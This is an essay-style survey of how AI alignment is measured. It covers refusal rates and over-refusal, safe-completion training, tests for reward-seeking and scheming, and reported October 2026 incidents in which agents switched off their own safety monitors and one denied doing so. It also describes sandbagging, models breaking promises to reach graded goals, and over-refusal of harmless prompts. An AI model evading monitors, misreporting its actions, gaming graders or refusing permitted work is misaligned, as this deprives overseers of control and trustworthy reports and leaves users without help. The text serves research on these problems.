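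Within a single training run, the two kinds of refusal do rise together. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of toxic prompts. As training continued, the models refused more toxic prompts and more harmless lookalikes, such as questions about killing a computer process. By the end, the two larger models refused over 90% of the toxic prompts, but also over 20% of the lookalikes. The researchers found that a training update on a toxic prompt also strongly affects how the model responds to its lookalikes, so training a model to refuse the toxic prompt makes it more likely to refuse the lookalikes too.

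Over-refusal can be a side effect of alignment pressure when everything else is the same. The relationship probably disappears when comparing models from different companies, because the companies start from different models, use different data and make different efforts to correct over-refusal.

### Counting refusals

Researchers usually count refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot", using a classifier trained to recognise refusals, or asking a general-purpose language model to judge each response (*Measuring What Matters*, 2025).

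Phrase matching misses refusals that are worded unusually. A model might respond to a dangerous request by explaining that the plan is illegal and suggesting professional help, without apologising or saying that it can't assist. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a "soft deflection" with no real content as a refusal, and uses a judge model partly because keyword matching handles such cases badly. Refusal wording also differs between developers. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a detector that matched only one model family's wording would report no refusals for the others.

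Phrase matching can also count a harmful answer as a refusal if the response opens with a refusal phrase. While testing a method for making specialised models safer, Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found that a mathematics model sometimes opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer.

How much these errors matter depends on the models. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three people labelled responses to XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them. Phrase matching agreed with their consensus 90.0% of the time, and a trained classifier 96.3%. Weidener and colleagues found that phrase matching agreed with their panel of judges on 97.3% of 150 prompts. All four disagreements were hedged refusals that the phrase list had missed.

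The gap was much larger for a model without alignment training. On the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B, Chawla and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 16.9% by phrase matching, while judge models scored 49.1% of its responses as safe. The model often produced incoherent or repetitive text, which is harmless but isn't a refusal. Their safety method screened out incoherent text, but even with it on, phrase matching averaged 6 to 14 points below the judges, depending on the benchmark.

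Comparing released models by refusal rate can be badly misleading. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to several OpenAI models. Phrase matching classified 98.7% of GPT-5.2's responses as refusals, but only 46.0% of GPT-6-Luna's. Yet judges found harmful answers in just 1.3% of GPT-5.2's responses and 2.7% of GPT-6-Luna's. Lee and colleagues don't establish what GPT-6-Luna's remaining responses contained, those neither classified as refusals nor judged harmful. They may have been polite refusals, safe general information or failed attempts at the chemistry, and only the last would be worrying in a more capable model.

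### Safety training without more refusals

Developers have also begun to train models to refuse less and answer more carefully. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. In 2025 OpenAI adopted one such method, which it calls safe-completions, for GPT-5.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that their earlier training taught models to judge the request. This made the models easy to fool. OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details when asked a neutrally worded question about setting off fireworks material from a distance. It refused a slightly more suspicious-sounding version that asked for the same information.

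Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward is

reward = h · s

where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it follows the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A detailed answer to a dangerous question might have an h of 1 and an s of 0, which gives a reward of 0. A bare refusal might have an h of 0.2 and an s of 1, for a reward of 0.2. A general overview that leaves out the dangerous details could earn 0.6 if it is also fully safe. The model therefore learns to give the overview where the policy allows one.

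OpenAI compared two versions of a model that had the same architecture, other training data and amount of safety training. The first learned to refuse and the second learned safe-completions. Human reviewers rated 87% of the first version's responses and 90% of the second's as safe. They found the second version's response more helpful 53% of the time and the first's 30% of the time. The second version also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe responses. However, an automated grader found that it failed slightly more often on openly malicious requests about illegal activity.

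The average helpfulness of safe answers to malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal scores 1, so bare refusals must have become much less common. An outsider who counted them would probably have concluded that the second version had received less safety training, although both versions had received the same amount.

The released models o3 and GPT-5 show a similar pattern, though they differ in many other ways. On prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. Comparing refusal rates would not show this improvement, because refusal rates don't measure how harmful the unsafe answers are.

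*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, September 2026) splits a typical safety example into a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim trained pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, and changed only which of these parts the safety answers contained. The table shows how often the models answered the harmful requests in one benchmark and the harmless lookalikes in another. J is the difference between the two rates.

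| Model | Safety answers contain | Harmful answered | Harmless answered | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statement and rationale | 2% | 39% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statement only | 3% | 48% | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rationale only | 2% | 71% | 0.69 |
| Mistral-7B | Statement and rationale | 1% | 49% | 0.48 |
| Mistral-7B | Statement only | 5% | 56% | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | Rationale only | 4% | 75% | 0.71 |

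Leaving out the refusal statement nearly doubled the share of harmless requests that Llama answered, without increasing the share of harmful requests it answered. On an even mix of these prompts, its refusal rate would have dropped from about 80% to 64%. The researchers suggest that stock refusals teach a model to react to alarming words instead of to what the user wants. Consistent with this, rationales that named the particular activity worked better than those that only mentioned "such a request".

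Safety declined slightly. On a second set of harmful requests, the share that Llama answered rose from 2% to 6%, and Mistral's rose from 0% to 6%. The models resisted jailbreaks about equally well with or without the statement. All of these runs had a safety-data fraction of 20%, so one could not have identified the better recipe from that fraction or from the refusal rate.

### Costs that refusal counts miss

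Safety training can make a model less helpful even when it doesn't refuse. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four large open models with versions whose weights had been directly edited to remove the refusal mechanism. They gave both versions harmless prompts that look sensitive, in English and five other languages, and asked a judge model which response was more helpful. They measured the loss of helpfulness by how often the judge preferred the edited version.

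On the hardest prompts, extra refusals explained most of the aligned model's disadvantage. On the two easier sets, the two versions usually refused at nearly the same rate, so refusals explained little of it. When both versions answered and the edited one was preferred, it was usually because its advice was more practical or covered more ground. A reader who saw only the aligned model's answer might not notice anything missing.

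Safety training generally had worse side effects outside English, and in many cases it also protected users of those languages less. Qwen3 had mild side effects in some languages, but only because its safety training did little there. Similarly, a model may rarely refuse harmless prompts only because its safety training had little effect.

The edited models are only a stand-in for models that never had safety training. Removing the refusal mechanism leaves other effects of that training in place, and the edit may change how a model writes. Yoon and colleagues therefore checked whether the edit damaged some languages more than others, and repeated the safety training from scratch on matched checkpoints.

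An average refusal rate can also hide that a model refuses prompts about some groups more often than others. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts in a benchmark about social groups, but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Llama-3-8B, a closely related model, refused to respond to a user who had written only that they were proud to be Jewish.

### Where refusal rates are useful

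Measuring refusal rate by phrase matching costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time, whereas a company can update or withdraw a commercial judge model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses phrase matching to measure over-refusal for this reason, and notes that earlier researchers found it close to human judgement on two standard test sets. Phrase matching worked less well on a pretrained model that hadn't learned the usual refusal phrases.

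People and programs also agree more readily on what counts as a refusal than on what counts as harm. In Al Hasan and Biswas's comparison of two judges, over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.990, but harmful compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.356. The judges put Llama-3.1-8B's over-refusal at 8.61% and 8.71%, but its harmful compliance at 0.11% and 1.12%, a tenfold difference. Harmful compliance is closer to what developers care about, but a small difference in it between two models may reflect the choice of judge more than the models.

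Refusal rates work best for comparing versions of one model on a fixed set of prompts labeled by harmfulness. Across 703 matched trials, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 112 times where Opus 4.6 had answered, and the reverse happened only once, which is far too lopsided to be chance. Of the 23 prompts that Opus 4.7 newly refused, 21 were labeled benign and two were labeled borderline.

The comparison still has to use the same system prompt, filters and way of counting refusals for every model. It is also hard to interpret if the developer switches from refusals to safe-completions between versions, and it is a poor measure of what a model does when it acts as an agent.

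Refusal results for one model version may not hold for the next. Al Hasan and Biswas describe refusal behaviour as stable within model families, but their statistical tests were inconclusive because each family had so few members. On OR-Bench, over-refusal was 10.4% for Llama-2-7B, 11.1% for Llama-3-8B and 3.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Harmful compliance stayed below 0.5% for all three, so over-refusal fell sharply with almost no change in safety on that test.

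## Judging alignment from behaviour in tests and in use

Looking directly at a model's behaviour makes sense because training settings and refusal rates are only proxies for it. But researchers can only observe a model in particular situations, and two models that behave identically in those situations may do so for different reasons.

### The same model with and without the training

Developers can usually compare a trained model with a saved copy from just before its alignment training, whereas economists can't rerun 2008 with a different interest rate. This comparison also avoids the circularity in Sumner's definition of tight money, because the baseline is an earlier version of the model instead of a target.

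Few companies publish these earlier copies. The Allen Institute for AI does so for its open model OLMo 3, which went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, and then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) tests the 32-billion-parameter version after each stage on opinion-survey questions. The table covers 29 questions, asked about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, on subjects that safety training often targets, such as domestic violence and religious tolerance. Accuracy is 1 if the model's answer matches the country's average response and 0 if it is as far away as the scale allows.

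| After | Questions refused | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

All three versions have the same size and the same pretraining, so their differences come from the later training stages or from chance. The last stage, which used rewards that a program can check, added 17 points to the refusal rate, nearly twice as much as DPO did. Such rewards sound unrelated to survey questions about religion, so anyone going by the names of the stages would probably have misjudged which one raised refusals more.

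Accuracy barely moved in the last stage, so a tester who scored only the answers would have concluded that the stage changed nothing. When models refused, the researchers used the probabilities they gave to the possible answers to see what they would have answered. Across 26 models, these hidden answers were slightly closer to the surveys than the answers the models gave when they did not refuse (0.718 against 0.690). There is little sign that training removed the models' knowledge of what people in these countries think, though the refused questions may just have been easier.

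These figures measure the effect of whole training stages, so they don't isolate the effect of the safety data. That would require repeating a stage without the safety data, which is at least possible with an open model. The 35.7% also comes from English prompts that told the model to imagine being a national of the country, and other wordings might give a different figure. More refusals aren't necessarily an improvement, either. Here the training made the model less willing to report survey findings, which few developers would choose as a goal.

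An effect measured on one model may not carry over to another. OpenAI had reported that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, with rewards for traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction, improved its models' behaviour broadly. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce this with open models. They trained gpt-oss-20b for 100 steps, with 16 answers to each of 32 prompts per step, and it improved on subjects outside the training data and on separate alignment tests. Two newer open models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data wasn't good enough to teach the newer models much, and the models had less room to improve.

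Chance differences between training runs can also be a serious problem. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, letting it choose the reward for each of its answers. Some of the resulting models claimed to have human feelings, others professed love for the universe, and at least one mostly produced hyphenated nonsense. This was a toy project, and letting a model grade itself probably exaggerates small early differences, but ordinary training has some of the same randomness. If a misconduct rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the difference between single runs of two training setups has a standard deviation of about 7, so a 10-point improvement could easily be due to chance. Averaging five runs of each setup reduces the standard deviation of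 the difference to about 3.

### When two motives produce the same behaviour

Suppose one model tries to give users what they need, and another tries to get high scores from its grader, the person or program that rates its answers. As long as the grader rewards what users need, both models behave the same way and earn the same reward. Testers can tell them apart only in cases where the grader would reward something other than what users need.

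Researchers have seen simpler versions of this problem for years. In one case, developers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right instead, which nobody could have noticed without moving the coin.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research (2026) tried to measure reward-seeking in language models. They define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but apparently stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about this and answered 4.

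A prompt like that can identify a reward-seeker, but it isn't reliable, because a capable model may suspect a trick and respond according to what it thinks the real grader will reward. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it instead. They used synthetic documents, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks, written as though some false claim about the grader were true.

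One set of documents would not have been enough to show why a model's behaviour changed. Python programmers can build a list with a loop or with a more compact form called a comprehension. If a model reads that graders reward comprehensions and then writes more of them, it may be trying to please the grader. But it may also have inferred that users like comprehensions, or be more likely to write them simply because it has read about them so often.

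The researchers dealt with this by training two copies of the model. For one copy, the grader preferred comprehensions and the developer preferred loops. For the other, the preferences were reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the developer prefers them)

Both copies had read about comprehensions and loops, so familiarity would not produce a positive gap. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap, and one that followed neither authority would have a gap of zero.

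The researchers applied this to several checkpoints (saved copies) from a single reinforcement learning run on OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On neutral matters of coding style, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. As a control, they also paired authorities that did not include the grader, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against a fictional European law. Those gaps stayed small, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more willing to obey whatever the documents described.

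Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) then tested honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that demanded honesty, and the other copy's documents described the reverse. The paper reports the share of promises that each copy broke.

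| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

An ordinary honesty test could rank these two checkpoints either way. If both believed the grader was rewarding honesty, the later one would look better, breaking 9% of its promises compared with 24% for the earlier one. If both believed the grader was rewarding results, the later one would look far worse. A single honesty score is therefore hard to interpret unless we know what the model thought the tester wanted. The researchers found the same pattern in a second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

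They also checked the method on models whose leanings they already knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the largest gap for each version favoured the authority it had been trained to flatter. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had separately trained a version of the same model to cheat on coding tasks. That version's average grader gap was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less for a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's view that this model had absorbed the cheating less deeply.

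This is good evidence that the method measures something real, but the main result comes from one training run. The checkpoints had no safety training, so they don't show how the released o3 behaved. Fine-tuning on false documents may also have changed the models in other ways, and a more capable model might realise that the documents were false. Anthropic has reported related findings with different methods. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it.

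Other motives could fit the same training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a model might want each action to be reinforced, or want to be deployed whatever its reward. A model that wanted to be deployed might side with OpenAI's leadership in these tests because it decides which models to release. The model would then look loyal to its developers for a reason they wouldn't like.

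### How varied training could favour reward-seeking

It may seem odd that training for capability would make a model care more about its grader, when nobody rewarded that. But training can spread a trait that the reward never mentions, as long as the trait goes along with something the reward does favour. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to describe this. If the possible answers and their traits stay fixed, then

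change in the average trait = Cov(w, s)

Here, s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and w is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The average is over the answers the model gives before the update.

Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 2% of its attempts at a task. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time and the rest succeed 40% of the time. If each round of training scales the probability of each kind of attempt in proportion to its success rate, the 2% becomes about 3% after one round and 54% after ten.

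In a simulation, the researchers varied how common the trait was at the start and how strongly it was associated with good answers, and the equation tracked its spread very well. A trait that no answer showed could not spread, however useful it would have been. They also applied the equation to small language models.

In the example, the success rates stay fixed. In real training, the model also gets better at the task itself, and if its ordinary attempts catch up to 60%, thinking about the grader no longer helps. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, treats this as a race between two ways of earning reward, with expected reward in each task equal to

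p · (success when reasoning about the reward) + (1 − p) · (success otherwise)

where p is the chance that the model reasons about the reward. Training changes p and both success rates. The author's main examples assume that reasoning about reward helps from the beginning and carries over well from one task to another, while ordinary skills hardly carry over. Under these assumptions, reward-seeking wins once training covers enough different tasks. The rarer it is at the start, the more tasks are needed.

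Suppose a developer has a fixed total of 100,000 training updates. If they are spread evenly over 10 tasks, the model gets 10,000 updates of practice at each. If they are spread over 1,000 tasks, it gets only 100 at each, so its ordinary skills stay poor. A habit that carries over perfectly from one task to another benefits from all 100,000 updates in both cases.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, develops these ideas into a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Its authors, who also include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

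Like reward-seeking, working out what the user wants helps in almost any task. When the grader is accurate, the two strategies should get about the same reward, so training should not strongly favour either. Reward-seeking has an advantage where the grader makes mistakes, or where a task is so unclear that guessing the scoring rule helps. The effect of variety in the training environments should therefore depend on how good the graders are. Developers choose how many environments to use, so this is also a case where a training setting could turn out to be informative, though few people would think that number has anything to do with alignment.

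### Anti-scheming training and awareness of tests

Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested a method of training models not to scheme. Apollo Research reports that the method significantly reduced covert behaviour but did not eliminate it. It adds that the models' growing ability to recognise tests of their alignment made the results harder to interpret.

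To see why, write the rate of covert actions in a set of tests as

covert rate = a · c₁ + (1 − a) · c₀

where a is the share of tests that the model recognises as tests, c₁ is how often it acts covertly in those, and c₀ is how often it does so in the others. Suppose that before training it recognises 20% of the tests and acts covertly in 2% of these and 20% of the rest. The overall rate is 16.4%.

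Training could then lower this rate in two ways. It might teach the model to recognise 80% of the tests and change nothing else, which would lower the rate to 5.6%. Or it might leave recognition at 20% and cut both kinds of covert action by two-thirds, which would lower the rate to 5.5%. In ordinary use, where the model rarely has reason to suspect a test, the first model would still act covertly almost 20% of the time and the second less than 7%.

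It is hard to find out which happened by reading the model's reasoning and counting how often it mentions being tested. OpenAI found that by the end of training focused on capabilities, some models reasoned so elaborately about how they were being assessed that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in an alignment test, or even in training. A model can also suspect it is being tested and act on that suspicion without writing it down.

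Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In a comment on the anti-scheming study, Højmark described a model that received more capability training after its anti-scheming training. The model often tried to work out what an evaluation was for and how to score well. In tests for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), it often seemed to conclude that it was supposed to do badly, and then did badly. Someone who saw only the score could have taken the poor result as a sign of a hidden motive, when the model may have been trying to do what the testers wanted.

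Sorting the results by whether the model mentioned a test would not show how much of the apparent improvement came from awareness of being tested. The tests that models recognise are probably more artificial, and the misconduct in them may be more or less tempting, so a difference in behaviour might not come from awareness. It is better to run the same test twice and change only the clues that it is a test, or to change the model's beliefs about being tested, as Højmark and colleagues did. If covert behaviour rises sharply when the clues are removed, much of the apparent improvement came from awareness.

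### Conversations and agents

Safety training can also improve a model's behaviour in one kind of situation without changing it in another. Many safety tests are short conversations, but companies increasingly use models as agents, which run programs, edit files and work for hours with little supervision.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of risky conversations and 10% of risky agentic tasks, and safety training based on conversations lowers the rate in conversations to 1% but doesn't change the rate in agentic tasks. On a test set of 95% conversations and 5% agentic tasks, misconduct falls from 10% to about 1.5%. That score is accurate, but a company that uses the model only as an agent would still see misconduct in 10% of risky tasks.

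The simple but expensive remedy is for developers to measure alignment pressure separately in each kind of situation and report the results side by side. An average is useful only when its mix of situations resembles the one in which people will use the model, and when many companies use a model, there is no single mix to match.

### The October 2026 incidents

Behaviour in use avoids some of these problems because the tasks are real. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents weakened systems meant to catch misbehaviour. On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol, which had been instructed not to send messages on the company's chat app, switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its monitor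 while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI had also seen several other cases in which agents launched software with the monitoring switched off.

Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that both incidents happened during internal coding work and that OpenAI did not class them among its most severe. This is partly why they are informative. A test of whether an agent will disable its monitor would probably give it a reason to, such as a goal that the monitor would interfere with. In the first case, the only obvious reason was a routine instruction about chat messages, which the agent may have read as ruling out alerts too. Few test designers would think to combine such an instruction with a monitor that sends alerts, but the combination arose in the course of enough real work.

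It is much less clear from the incidents why the agents did it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI said that this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. An agent might switch off the alerts because it follows instructions too eagerly or because it is trying to avoid being monitored. The false denial looks more suspicious, though the agent may not have noticed that the monitor was missing from the code it had copied. OpenAI could investigate by repeating the tasks with small changes. Over-eagerness is more likely if an agent also removes a harmless program that gets in its way, while removing only monitors would make it more likely that the agent is avoiding them.

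Nor can anyone work out how often agents misbehave by counting published incidents. The count is roughly

tasks × rate of misconduct × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose one company's agents carry out 10 million tasks and misbehave in one of every 100,000. The company detects 80% of these 100 cases and publishes half of those it detects, so it reports 40. Another company's agents carry out a million tasks and misbehave in one of every 10,000, which is also 100 cases. This company detects 20% of them and publishes half of those, so it reports 10. The second company has a quarter as many published incidents, but its agents misbehave ten times as often.

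In incidents like OpenAI's, an agent that switches off its monitor makes its later misconduct harder to detect, so the number of recorded incidents could fall as the problem gets worse. Companies could make their counts more useful by also publishing the number of tasks. They could estimate the share of incidents they detect by staging some and seeing how many their monitors catch.

Even an accurate rate of misconduct would show only how far the agents were from their target. To measure how much the alignment training had helped, OpenAI would need to know how the same agents would have behaved without it. Giving real work to agents without that training to find out would be reckless.

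### Where the comparison with monetary policy fails

Alignment has no single outcome comparable to nominal GDP, which Sumner could watch. Developers want models to be honest, helpful, willing to accept correction and unwilling to assist with weapons, and a change that improves one of these traits can harm another. Combining them into an overall measure requires a judgement about how much each matters.

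Like economists, alignment researchers haven't fully agreed on their target. This matters less for measuring pressure than for deciding whether a model is aligned overall, because researchers can report the pressure on each behaviour separately. A developer can also state its targets in advance, and if one model does better than another on all of them, nobody needs to weigh the targets against each other.

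A more serious difference between models and economies is that a model could recognise a test and behave well only then. People change their behaviour when they expect a new monetary policy, as Lucas argued, but the sales that statisticians record are real and would have happened without the measurement. If developers train models until they pass a known set of tests, passing becomes even weaker evidence of alignment, as Goodhart's law predicts. Evidence from ordinary use helps, as do tests that change what the model believes, but neither can rule out a model that behaves well only while it thinks someone might be checking.

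Rare failures are also much more important in alignment. A statistics office that misses a few odd transactions will still get GDP about right, whereas a single disastrous action by an agent could outweigh millions of good ones. If a model passes n independent tests without failing any, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is about

3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be one in a thousand. If people gave the model 10 million similar tasks a week, that would mean 10,000 failures a week. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million tests that all resemble real tasks, with no failures. Developers can do better by searching for failures, for instance by asking people or other models to try to provoke them. A search can find a failure, but it doesn't show how often that failure will happen in use.

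Researchers can train an AI model repeatedly, whereas a central bank has only one history to study. Friedman had to rely on the few suitable monetary disturbances he could find in the historical record. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

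The largest models cost too much to train a hundred times. Developers can reduce the cost by repeating only the last stage of training from the same saved copy, or by experimenting on smaller models. But results from smaller models may not apply to larger ones. Samyani and Jozdien found that results can fail to carry over even between models of broadly similar size. Results may not apply to later models either. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research wrote that it now gives tests of existing models lower priority than research on how scheming arises, and that such tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do."

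### Reporting settings alongside outcomes

These difficulties give developers a good reason to publish their training settings as well as their test results. Suppose 95% of models that serve users would pass some honesty test, and so would 90% of reward-seekers. A pass would then tell us almost nothing about which kind a model is. If we had estimated a 10% chance that a model was a reward-seeker, based on its training history, a pass would lower that only to 9.5%. An estimate of 50% for another model would fall to about 49%. Nearly all of the difference between the two final estimates would come from what we knew about the models' training.

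Knowing β or the share of safety data would help less than knowing what the graders rewarded, how often they were wrong, how many environments the training covered, and whether the developers had trained on anything resembling the tests. Nobody can yet turn these details into a probability as precise as 10% or 50%, but they would help outsiders decide how far to trust a good score and let other researchers repeat the training on their own models.

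Saved checkpoints would be more useful still. In the o3 run, the late checkpoint alone would have shown a large grader gap, but only comparing it with an earlier one showed that the gap had grown during training. Højmark and colleagues recommend looking for reward-seeking during training, not only after release. By the time of release, a company may have added safety training that teaches the model which answers its graders score highly, and the two kinds of model would be harder to tell apart.
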